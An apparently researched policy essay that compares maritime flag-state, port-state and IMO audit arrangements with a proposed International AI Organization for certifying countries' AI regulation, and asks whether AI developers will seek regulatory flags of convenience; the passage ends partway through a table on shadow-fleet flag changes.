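# Flag states, port states and flags of convenience as models for governing AI

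## How flag states, port states and the IMO govern ships

A merchant ship on an international voyage spends most of its time outside the territory of any country, so international law gives it a nationality. The country whose flag the ship flies, its flag state, must certify the ship and control it wherever it sails. A country whose port the ship enters, a port state, may inspect it against international standards and keep it in port until the owner fixes whatever falls short. Governments agree on those standards at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency that also audits how well its member states apply them.

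People who write about AI governance have borrowed from this arrangement in two ways. Some take the IMO as a model for an international body that would certify countries' AI regulation. Others expect AI companies to seek an equivalent of the flag of convenience, the flag of a country that registers foreign-owned ships, usually with lower taxes and lighter rules. Judging either use takes some knowledge of how the regime works at sea, which is easiest to get by following one ship. Suppose a Greek company buys a fifteen-year-old oil tanker, registers it in Liberia and sends it to Rotterdam with a cargo of crude.

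### Registration and the genuine link

The company itself chose Liberia. Under Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state sets its own conditions for giving ships its nationality. One state may require owners to be from its own country, while another accepts any ship that meets its technical rules and whose owner pays its fees. Critics, especially trade unions, call the second kind flags of convenience. The neutral term is open registry, and more than 70 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage now sails under one.

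Article 91 does contain one condition for every state: "There must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship." The Convention does not define the link or attach any consequence to its absence. The phrase goes back to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts treaties, which wanted in 1956 to ensure that a flag state could control its ships. A common proposal was to require majority beneficial ownership in the flag state, but national practice varied so much that the commission left the term open. Its draft also made other states' recognition of a ship's nationality depend on the link, but a conference in 1958 dropped that provision. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea later held in the *Saiga* case that other states cannot use a missing link to challenge a registration. So the Dutch authorities must treat the tanker as Liberian even if its owners have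 no connection to Liberia.

Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under one flag only, and on the high seas it falls under the exclusive jurisdiction of that flag's state, with a few exceptions such as piracy. A French warship that meets a foreign tanker in mid-ocean may not board it to inspect the steering gear, even if the tanker has a bad reputation. A ship with a fraudulent registration is stateless and does not have this protection.

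In return, the flag state takes on the duties in Article 94 (United Nations, 1982). Liberia must effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control over the tanker. This covers the ship's construction, equipment and seaworthiness, the crew's training and working conditions, surveys before registration and at intervals afterwards, and an inquiry after any serious accident. Enforcement under Article 94 is weak. Another state with clear grounds to suspect neglect can only report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate itself and, "if appropriate", act.

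### Surveys on the flag state's behalf

Liberia is a small country, and a tanker flying its flag may need its next survey in a Korean shipyard. Flag states therefore delegate to classification societies, private bodies that survey ships' hulls and machinery and often issue the official certificates in the flag state's name. A body with that authority is formally called a recognized organization, and most recognized organizations are classification societies, according to the IIMS's *Paris MOU updates the list of white, gray and black lists*. An IMO code still obliges flag states to keep controls over these bodies, confirm that each has the resources for the work, and tell the IMO which ones they have authorized, according to the *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2022) from the ICS, the shipowners' trade association.

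The owner pays the society and can take the ship to a competitor, so there is reason to worry about lenient surveys. Few inspections lead to a detention that the port inspector blames on a big society. Maritime Cyprus' *Paris MOU 2024 performance lists for Flag states and Recognized Organizations (ROs)* (2025) lists 36 such detentions in 23,476 inspections for the Norwegian-based DNV, 30 in 12,071 for Lloyd's Register and two in 6,438 for the American Bureau of Shipping. These figures exclude all other detentions. The Paris MoU, a group of maritime authorities in Europe and Canada that inspect foreign ships, is giving up this way of counting. Its *Information on new RO performance calculation* has inspectors link each serious defect to the certificate it concerns, and so to the society that issued or endorsed that certificate. The societies' figures will probably look worse once the new lists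 start in July 2027, even if the ships are no different.

A valid certificate also doesn't guarantee that the equipment works. In autumn 2025 the same authorities ran an inspection campaign on ballast water, which ships must treat to avoid carrying species from one sea to another. The Paris MoU (2026) found that the core documents were mostly in order, but the treatment systems were often out of operation or unfamiliar to the crew.

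### Inspection in port

Once the tanker docks in Rotterdam, it is in Dutch territory and Liberia no longer has exclusive jurisdiction over it. Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships in port, with the power to detain those that do not meet international standards. The Paris MoU (2026) describes it as a way to enforce compliance where "the owner and flag State have failed in their responsibility".

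The European version began with labour conditions. In 1978 several western European maritime authorities drew up a memorandum in The Hague, mainly to enforce an International Labour Organization convention on life and work aboard ship. According to the Paris MoU, it was about to take effect when the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany on 16 March 1978. In *Amoco Cadiz*, Cedre, the French centre for research on water pollution, puts the spill at 223,000 tonnes of crude oil along 360 kilometres of coast. After a public outcry, governments negotiated a wider memorandum that covered safety at sea and pollution as well as working conditions. Fourteen countries signed it in Paris in January 1982, and it took effect that July.

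Port inspection might not have prevented that wreck. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, from the German shipping administration, attributes the wreck to a steering gear breakdown, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management, which seem like problems an inspector could catch. Yet Resources' *An Oil Spill and Its Aftermath* records that the ship was only four years old and had met every international safety requirement of the day. An inspector applying those requirements might well have let it sail. Port states enforce existing standards, so stricter inspection helps only to the extent that those standards are good.

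The Paris MoU has 27 member authorities, with Russia suspended since May 2022. It is an agreement between administrations rather than a treaty, but an EU directive makes its decisions binding on EU member states, according to *Regional Memoranda of Understanding* from the EU's maritime safety agency, EMSA. Authorities in Asia and the Pacific, Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, the Gulf and elsewhere have signed similar agreements, and the United States runs its own system.

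The tanker must report to the port before it arrives. The authorities work out a risk profile from the ship's type and age, its inspection history, and the records of its flag, its recognized organization and the company that runs it. They must inspect every ship in the top priority class. The British version, *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025), provides for an expanded inspection of a high-risk ship once six months have passed since its last one, and of oil tankers more than twelve years old at intervals that depend on the risk. A fifteen-year-old tanker would therefore be subject to expanded inspections.

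The inspector then checks papers, equipment and crew against the main shipping conventions. The Paris MoU's annual report for 2025, *Port State Control* (2026), records deficiencies in 9,879 of 16,474 inspections, or 60 per cent, with fire safety the most frequent category. Most deficiencies do not lead to detention. The inspector can give the master two weeks or until the next port to fix a minor fault, or can require a repair before departure. Authorities detain ships for serious deficiencies, and did so 688 times in 2025, or in 4.18 per cent of inspections. That rate was up from 4.03 per cent the year before and about 3 per cent just before the pandemic.

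PortNews reports that ships under flags with poorer records can be banned from all of the region's ports after multiple detentions. The amended EU directive, which takes effect in July 2027, sets a specific threshold for the worst group of flags. According to the European Parliament's summary, member states refuse access to a ship if its flag is on the low performance list and authorities have detained it more than twice in 36 months. Bans are rare, with fifteen in 2024 and nineteen in 2025.

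A flag state gains no advantage in port inspections by staying out of the conventions. The memorandum, as reprinted by BALMAS (2016), an Adriatic project on ballast water, commits each authority to inspect "without discrimination as to flag". Annex 1 in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* deals with the ships of non-parties, which get no more favourable treatment than other ships. If Liberia had never ratified the main safety convention, the Dutch inspector would still hold the tanker to an equivalent standard. Without this rule, a registry could attract owners by refusing to sign the conventions.

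The principle applies only to ships that come into port. A tanker that passes along the coast of a Paris MoU member without calling there falls outside the inspection system. Much of the shadow fleet, the ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil under lax or false flags, sails this way.

### How the Paris MoU ranks flags

A flag's record feeds into the risk profile of every ship that flies it, so a registry that lets standards slip costs its good owners as well as its bad ones. The Paris MoU sorts flags into a White, a Grey and a Black List by their detentions over three calendar years, and leaves out any flag with fewer than 30 inspections. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives two limits:

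Black-to-grey limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

Grey-to-white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections and p is the allowable detention rate, or yardstick, which the member authorities have set at 7 per cent. Np is the number of detentions a flag would have if its ships were detained at exactly that rate. The square root measures how much that number would vary by chance, and z, at 1.645, sets the margin at a 95 per cent level of certainty. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions being whole numbers.

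For a flag with 100 inspections, Np is 7 and Np(1 − p) is 7 × 0.93, or 6.51. The square root of 6.51 is about 2.55, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives about 4.2. The upper limit is 7 + 0.5 + 4.2, or about 11.7, and the lower limit is 7 − 0.5 − 4.2, or about 2.3. A flag with twelve or more detentions goes on the Black List, one with three to eleven on the Grey List, and one with two or fewer on the White List.

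The lists in force from July 2026 have 40 White, 19 Grey and 10 Black flags. A few of them show how the formula behaves (limits in whole detentions):

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | White up to | Black above | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 331 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
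| India | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | 0 | 6 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

India has a lower detention rate than Panama but is on a worse list, because one detention in 45 inspections is too little evidence to show that a flag's rate is below 7 per cent. The explanatory note describes White List flags as "significantly better than average". Panama's detention rate is higher than the recent average of about 4 per cent, but it still qualifies comfortably because the formula compares flags with a fixed rate of 7 per cent.

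The Paris MoU uses an "excess factor" to measure how far each flag on its Black List is over the limit. It raises the allowable rate three percentage points at a time and repeats the calculation until the flag no longer fails. Cameroon's factor is 7.14, so it would be over the limit even if the allowable rate were 25 per cent.

The Paris MoU will change this method for both flags and recognized organizations on 6 July 2027. The lists will also get new names. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1146* (2025) refers to "high, medium and low performance lists", the terms that the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* already uses for Asia and the Pacific. The Paris MoU has published the new cut-offs for recognized organizations and describes them as consistent with those for flags. High performance means a detention rate below the overall average, medium means a rate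 at or above the average but less than twice it, and low means a rate at least twice the average. If flags face the same test, Liberia and Panama would both fall to the medium list on their 2023–2025 figures, while the Marshall Islands would stay on the top list.

### The IMO audit of member states

Port inspectors judge Liberia's administration only by the Liberian-flagged ships that arrive in ports such as Rotterdam or Le Havre. The IMO audits the administration directly, under a scheme that has been mandatory since 2016. The IMO (2025) adopted the current audit rules on 3 December 2025 as Resolution A.1211(34), which replaced the earlier rules at the end of June 2026.

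Auditors nominated by member governments assess a state against an IMO code on implementing IMO treaties. The audit covers safety of life at sea, pollution from ships, training of seafarers, load lines, tonnage measurement and the prevention of collisions, and it examines the state's duties as a flag, port and coastal state. The auditors check whether the state has passed the necessary laws and enforces them, and how it selects and monitors the classification societies that act for it. They interview officials, read documents and watch some of the work.

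Every member must undergo an audit within a cycle of no more than nine years. The IMO (2026) finished the first cycle in June 2026 with 168 audits, which covered 94 per cent of its members, and the second will run from July 2027 to December 2036. A registry can double in size in one or two years, and the new rules try to fill the gap between audits with an online platform on which states keep their information up to date. A state can also use the platform to qualify for a limited on-site audit, if three percentages average 70 per cent or more: the share of treaty obligations for which it has supplied information indicating compliance, the share of its questionnaire answers that indicate compliance, and the share of past findings with completed corrections. The IMO is supposed to verify the data, but the first two percentages are based on what the state reports about itself.

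The audit procedure depends on the state's consent. An audit cannot start until the state has signed a memorandum with the IMO. The model text for this memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations and lets the state cancel on one month's notice. The state gets at least 18 months' warning of the projected audit date, and the members of the audit team need its approval.

Only the audited state, the audit team and the IMO's Secretary-General receive the audit's interim report and the auditors' working records. All member states receive the executive summary, the final report, the audited state's plan of corrections and later reports on its progress, though the audited state can first have sensitive material removed from the final and follow-up reports. The public can read those documents only if the audited state has agreed. Otherwise it sees a graphic of how fully the state has implemented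 the code. The IMO also shares lessons from groups of audits internally, without naming the states.

A state with bad findings has 90 days to submit a plan and up to three years after the audit to carry it out, and the IMO checks on the corrections within three to four years. If they are still incomplete, the state may keep filing progress reports. The framework, the procedures and the model memorandum contain no fine, suspension or loss of the right to register ships. The IMO's stated aim is to help states improve and to direct technical assistance where they need it, and governments would probably be less candid with auditors if a bad report could close their registry. But the system leaves a shipowner or insurer comparing two flags with little more than the graphic.

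The audit has one commercial consequence, which comes from the port states. Under the Paris MoU, a ship can qualify as low risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag state is on the White List and has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. The evidence only has to show that the audit took place, regardless of what the auditors found. Liberia meets both conditions in the July 2026 list.

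## The proposal to certify countries and restrict trade with the rest

In August 2023, twelve researchers, two of them from Microsoft, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The IAIO would certify that a country's regulation of AI meets an international standard, an approach known as jurisdictional certification. Member countries would restrict trade in AI goods and inputs with every country that lacks a certificate. A registry loses very little trade after a bad IMO audit, but a country that failed the IAIO's assessment would lose far more.

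The proposal covers civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that a state builds for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. It focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. The main worry behind it is that governments will compete by relaxing their rules. If one government thinks lax rules give its companies an edge, others come under pressure to follow.

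### Why the IAIO would certify countries

Under the IAIO, American regulators would inspect the leading American AI companies and Chinese regulators would inspect the leading Chinese ones, while the IAIO checked the regulators. Trager and colleagues chose this over direct international inspection, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear sites, mainly to protect companies' secrets. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities can require access to its internals and to the company's training methods, and inspectors from rival countries could take that knowledge home. Trager and colleagues also expect national regulators to act faster than the IAEA, which refers violations to the UN Security Council.

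To get a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. The proposal outlines laws that would require three licences, including one that a developer would need for each frontier model. Before training began, the developer would give the regulator details of the data, procedure and hardware, and the regulator would have the technical means to check that the training ran on that hardware. The company or an outside evaluator would assess the model's risks. The regulator would also control access to the finished model and require protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

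The company itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and compliance record. Operators of large data centres would need licences too. They would have to account for their chips, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects.

The proposal's example thresholds, from 2023, were 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for training a model and 1,000 high-end chips for a data centre. Newer laws set higher thresholds for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies above 10²⁶. Both laws require developers to manage and report risks, but neither requires a licence to train a model or operate a data centre.

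Many countries could not staff a regulator of this kind. Trager and colleagues would let such a country ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while its own courts and agencies kept the power to punish them. Flag states use classification societies in a similar way, but AI companies could not switch to a more lenient monitor as shipowners can. However, the IAIO would partly be judging its own monitoring when it certified a country whose companies it monitored, even if separate departments did the two jobs.

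### Making enforcement the default

Members would enforce the rules through conditional market access, trading in AI goods and inputs only with certified countries. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would not export specialized chips, models or other inputs to those countries. Certified countries might still not receive these exports, since governments also restrict chip sales for other reasons.

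*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of the proposal. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. This invites free riding, because a country that bans imports loses useful goods while all members benefit from the pressure on uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. A government that wants to keep buying from an uncertified country must then either repeal its law and risk its own certificate or persuade the other members to change the rules. Members would need collective action to avoid enforcement, whereas international agreements usually need it for enforcement.

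The paper concedes that the strong version would take more political will to launch, and that the exit of a key market could set off a cascade of departures. It also says the device has worked in parts of maritime regulation, but doesn't name one. The best candidate is probably the rule that ships of countries outside a convention get no more favourable treatment in port than members' ships. But a trade law also needs officials who apply it. If a large member passes the law and then ignores it, the others must be willing to withdraw its certificate and lose its market, which brings back the free-rider problem.

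The pressure on an outsider depends on how much it sells to members. Suppose a country earns a net $10 billion a year from AI exports (the numbers here are invented). Lax rules are worth $1 billion a year to it, because they lower its developers' costs and attract foreign companies. If members shut it out, it can find other buyers for half of what it sold them.

- If 70 per cent of its AI exports go to members, staying uncertified costs it 10 × 0.70 × 0.5, or $3.5 billion a year. That is more than lax rules bring in, so it seeks a certificate.
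- If 5 per cent go to members, the cost is 10 × 0.05 × 0.5, or $0.25 billion. The country keeps its lax rules and is $0.75 billion better off.

Joining and staying out cost a country the same when members account for 20 per cent of its sales. Export controls could still give a reason to join to the country that makes only 5 per cent of its sales to members. If losing access to members' chips costs it another $2 billion a year, its total loss from staying out is $2.25 billion.

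The choice of founding members therefore matters. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the IAIO could begin with "just a few major players", whose trade policies would lead other countries to join. That seems plausible if those players buy much of the world's AI or control its chips. If the founders were small markets, most countries would be in the same position as the country that sells 5 per cent.

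### What comes from shipping and what comes from elsewhere

The proposal has three models: the IMO; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel; and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering.

| In the proposal | At sea | Closest match in aviation or finance |
|---|---|---|
| A country licenses and supervises its AI developers | A flag state certifies and controls its ships | A national authority oversees its airlines |
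| The IAIO certifies countries | The IMO audits member states, with no pass mark | ICAO audits states and publishes their level of compliance; FATF lists countries with weak controls |
| Members refuse AI goods from uncertified countries | A port state inspects each foreign ship and can detain it | The United States can bar all of a country's airlines |

The IAIO import ban is less like port inspection in shipping than the table might suggest, because it would shut out every developer in an uncertified country, including careful ones. Port inspectors examine the ship itself, so a well-kept ship under a flag with a poor record can still trade, although it faces more inspections.

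This part of the proposal is more like aviation regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries oversee their airlines to ICAO standards, and can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognizes foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. The proposal takes the idea of testing results as well as laws from FATF, which assesses countries against eleven outcomes and puts those with weak measures on a grey or black list.

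Trager and colleagues treat the record of these regimes as evidence that an IAIO could work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries in compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Both figures are weak evidence. Aircraft and navigation improved enormously after 1944 for reasons that had little to do with audits. The FATF figure measures compliance with its rules, and Trager and colleagues note that it is hard to find out whether money laundering has fallen.

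The paper's account of the IMO is less accurate. It describes the IMO as a "central clearinghouse for compliance information" that national authorities then use in enforcement, and warns that a non-compliant state's ships can face detention or refusal of entry. For those consequences it cites an IMO question-and-answer page about maritime security. But the Paris MoU's port authorities judge flags by inspections they carry out themselves, and they check only whether an IMO audit took place.

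The IMO supplies common standards for inspectors to apply. A similar body for AI could be useful even if it never certified any countries, as long as countries with large markets did their own checking. Aviation also relies on national checks, since the FAA makes its own assessments of foreign regulators. Shipping offers no support for the plan's central body, whose verdict on a country would have economic consequences. The closest precedent for that is FATF's lists.

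### What would serve as the port

A port is a good checkpoint because a ship is large, has to stop there to deliver its cargo, and has an operator who will probably want to send it back. Nothing in AI has all three features.

#### Imported products

Members would require that any AI used to develop an imported product was trained in a certified country. Read literally, the rule covers a car whose engineers wrote some of its software with a model trained elsewhere, which a customs officer cannot discover by examining the car.

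Trager and colleagues point to chain-of-custody auditing, which the Forest Stewardship Council uses for wood. Certified firms trade the wood only among themselves, so their records trace it from forest to shop. For AI, each supplier would presumably have to declare the models it used, and auditors would compare the declaration with contracts, invoices and computer logs. Developers can also mark digital files so that others can check their origin and detect tampering.

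These methods work best on suppliers that want to comply. If a supplier runs a copied model on its own machines and deletes the logs, an auditor will find little evidence, and computer code carries no reliable trace of the model that wrote it. Weak detection would make the threat ineffective even against the country in the example that sells 70 per cent of its AI exports to members. If members catch only a quarter of those goods, the country's expected loss falls from $3.5 billion to about $0.9 billion, which is less than it gains from lax rules.

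#### Online access

Many customers use a model over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers. Members could forbid their companies to buy such a service from an uncertified country and order payment firms and app stores to drop it. A bank or a carmaker would probably obey, but an individual could get around the block with software that hides their location. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model themselves, and later restrictions on the developer will not remove those copies. The proposal acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls will probably need further development.

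#### Data centres

Data centres are the closest equivalent to a port. Training a frontier model takes many chips in a few places, and an operator that rents them out knows who is paying and how much computing they use. The operator can refuse service before the model exists. Reports from several operators would also help a regulator notice a developer that splits one training run between them to stay under the threshold.

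Relying on data centre operators for these checks would leave gaps, however. Google trains models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. An operator in an uncertified country would have no duty to check anyone. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a developer could train a model in a licensed data centre and then move it to smaller machines elsewhere. The model would no longer need the licensed data centre, whereas a tanker has to enter a port with every cargo.

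#### Chips

Controls on chips can affect data centres in uncertified countries. A chip is a physical object that only one owner can have at a time, and its supply chain depends on a few companies. The authors suggest exploring a register of who owns each AI chip, with a unique identifier in the hardware. But a chip that has crossed the border can keep working for years without returning for inspection, and better algorithms let developers do more with old chips.

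One of the twelve authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later co-led a report that is sceptical of such controls. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) concludes that technology controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. The World Internet Conference published it, and the report's contributors include staff of Alibaba and Tencent, which have an interest in ending US chip controls. Restricting the spread of AI is also a demanding test, because controls that fail to stop it could still make it slower and more expensive, and the IAIO would need only that to give countries a reason to join.

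The IAIO would thus have a fair amount of control over the training of new frontier models through data centres and chips, but much less over what people do with the models afterwards.

### Trade law, rival powers and secrets

Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions are compatible on their face with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which allow exceptions for safety, health and essential security, though they note that whether those rules apply to AI at all is debatable. If they do, a restriction may have to pass a necessity test, in which a WTO panel would consider the importance of the goal, the measure's contribution to it, the harm to trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect effective controls to pass this test.

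Ruling out alternatives to restricting trade may be harder than the proposal suggests. An uncertified country could argue that members should test its models one at a time, and cite port state control as proof that inspection regardless of origin is practical. Members would have to answer, with some justification, that a model is harder to inspect than a ship, because frontier models can have abilities that surprise their developers and some tests need access that a foreign company might refuse.

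Rivalry between the great powers is a more basic obstacle. The permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and in safe air travel. Their interests in AI regulation diverge more, and some might use the IAIO to learn about their rivals' companies. The proposal therefore leaves open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. It suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Harack sees an advantage in the plan not needing a treaty. That would make it easier to start without a reluctant power, but a group without the United States would lack the home regulator of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

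Even if national regulators carry out the inspections, changing the international standards can reveal secrets. Suppose an American company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would then be too high to cover some of these models, so the IAIO ought to lower it to 10²⁴. If the United States explained why, it would alert foreign competitors to the discovery.

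The IAEA faced a similar problem when it began to use intelligence from national governments after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. It limited access to a few staff, had them sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. The IAIO could copy these measures, or it could accept a country's recommended standard without seeing the technical reasons for it. The authors expect such procedures to help but not to solve the problem fully.

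### What exists in late 2026

The authors wanted a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the structure of the regime within six months. They cited as a precedent the 1944 convention that created ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month. More than three years after the proposal, no international body certifies countries' AI regulation, and no group of countries makes trade in AI depend on such a certificate.

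Governments have moved closer to the idea of common standards. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The US government took a different course that month, when President Trump brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

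The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text and list of signatories. Nine countries signed, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China and Google are not on the list. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a system of incident reports and alerts. They commit to compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

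In shipping terms, these are mostly the duties of flag states. The Call has no counterpart to the port state, because it creates no procedure for judging whether a signatory's regulation is adequate and no penalty if it is not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he named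 aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that earned trust because governments held their makers to account. He proposed that governments start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). An IAIO would need all of these before it could certify any country. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to handle the negotiations.

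## Whether AI developers will register where the rules are weakest

A shipowner who dislikes one country's rules can register in another within days and go on carrying the same cargo. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI companies to avoid regulation in similar ways. His main comparison is with offshore finance, where chains of shell companies keep money away from tax authorities. In his example, a firm wants to sell AI-written misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, but its own country forbids such sales. The firm therefore spreads the business across several countries, and no single regulator sees all of it. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey.

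Shipowners have built a worldwide system for choosing who regulates them, even though a tanker is enormous and easy to track. Nussbaum reasons that the owners of software should be even harder to constrain. He concedes that in 2023 the best models belonged to large companies with a lot to lose, but he expects models to get smaller and cheaper and to spread to less careful organizations. He predicts "at least some level" of a race to the bottom.

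The July 2025 Human Progress essay *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* welcomes the prospect of AI developers registering where the rules are weakest. It argues that governments, like restaurants on the same street, do better when their customers can leave. It says licensing would protect established companies such as OpenAI and let officials decide which products exist. The essay names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups, mostly because of low taxes and easy company formation. It warns Washington with the example of shipping, where the United States registered half of the world's capacity in the 1950s and registers 0.57 per cent today.

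### The record of the large open registries

Open registries have won the competition for ships. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) puts the world fleet at 2.5 billion deadweight tons, a measure of carrying capacity. Liberia has 447 million, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45 per cent of the total. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* covers only the ten largest open registries, and counts that include the smaller ones exceed 70 per cent.

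The biggest open registries do fairly well in port inspections, which suggests that shipowners are not simply looking for the weakest rules. Among the 69 flags in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Bahamas ranks 15th, Malta 16th, the Marshall Islands 21st, Liberia 29th and Panama 36th, all on the White List. The Marshall Islands ranks above the United Kingdom and Greece, which have slightly lower detention rates but far fewer inspections. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that none of the five has more than one negative indicator out of 19. The shipowners' own association publishes the table, but it draws on port inspections and treaty ratifications.

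Panama's recent history suggests that a registry can turn away business and stay large. It has removed more than 650 ships since 2019 and has announced it will stop accepting tankers and bulk carriers over 15 years old, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from RUSI, a London security think tank. The Maritime Executive's *big three* reports that Panama also tightened its screening and checked high-risk ships before they reached European ports. Panama lost about 5 per cent of its tonnage in the process, but it returned to the White List and kept about 15 per cent of the market.

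This is better evidence for competition between jurisdictions than anything in the Human Progress essay, but it depends on inspections by port states, which the essay leaves out. An owner with good ships wants a respectable flag because it brings fewer inspections. Without them, a registry that turned old tankers away would mainly be giving up fees.

The decline of the American flag is also a weaker warning than it looks. Its share in the 1950s owed a lot to wartime shipbuilding, and a country can lose registrations without losing its shipping industry. Greek, Chinese and Japanese owners have the largest fleets, wherever they register them. North American owners still have 4 per cent of world capacity, several times the American flag's share.

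### Why other countries must accept a bad flag

Although the big registries have good records, other countries have little legal recourse against a flag state that doesn't care about its reputation. In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa under the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. When Saint Vincent took the case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognize the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator and therefore no genuine link to the ship.

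The tribunal rejected this argument in its 1999 judgment, *Saiga (No 2)*, reasoning that the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to let other states challenge a registration. A ruling for Guinea would have cast doubt on the registration of most of the world's merchant fleet, since so many owners have no connection to their flag state. But the judgment leaves a government with no obvious next step when a flag state ignores a report that it is neglecting its duties.

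### The shadow fleet

Gabon shows how a registry can make a business out of weak rules. In 2018 it authorized Intershipping Services, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, to run its register. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, from its register, Gabon quickly registered them, according to RUSI. By 2024 Gabon had the fastest-growing registry in the world by tonnage. Britain and the EU imposed sanctions on Intershipping in July 2025.

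Liberia and the Marshall Islands have largely answered the old complaint about flags of convenience, that small countries were unable to control ships on the other side of the world. They use a few offices in shipping centres, reputable classification societies and the power to strike off bad ships. Other registries, which the trade journal *Lloyd's List* calls "flags of deceit", grow by taking in the ships that others expel. They are unwilling to control those ships, and training or an IMO audit will not change that.

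Unwillingness is hard to prove, however, because a government may not know what its contractor is doing. It may also earn little from the arrangement. The Cook Islands registered around 50 ageing tankers in 2024 but expected only NZ$66,000 a year from its registry. A government in that position could probably be persuaded to give up the business, and Comoros has already stopped private operators from issuing certificates and taken over the work itself.

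*Flags of Deceit* (Brunila 2026) measures which flags the sanctioned ships of the Russian shadow fleet have moved to. It uses a sample of 807 ships taken from OpenSanctions, a public database, in February 2026, and has flag data for 797 of them. Each ship counts once, however often it has changed flags. A ship with three past flags and one current flag adds a third of a departure to each old flag and one arrival to the new one. A flag's "sink score" is its arrivals divided by its departures plus one, so it is high for flags that gain ships and seldom lose them. Cameroon scores 51.84 / (3.28 + 1), or about 12, while Panama scores 2.7.

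The table sets Brunila's totals, rounded to whole ships, beside the port inspectors' lists:

| Flag | Arrivals | Departures | Paris MoU list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 157 | 57 | White |
| Russia | 80 | 4 | Grey |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 | Black |
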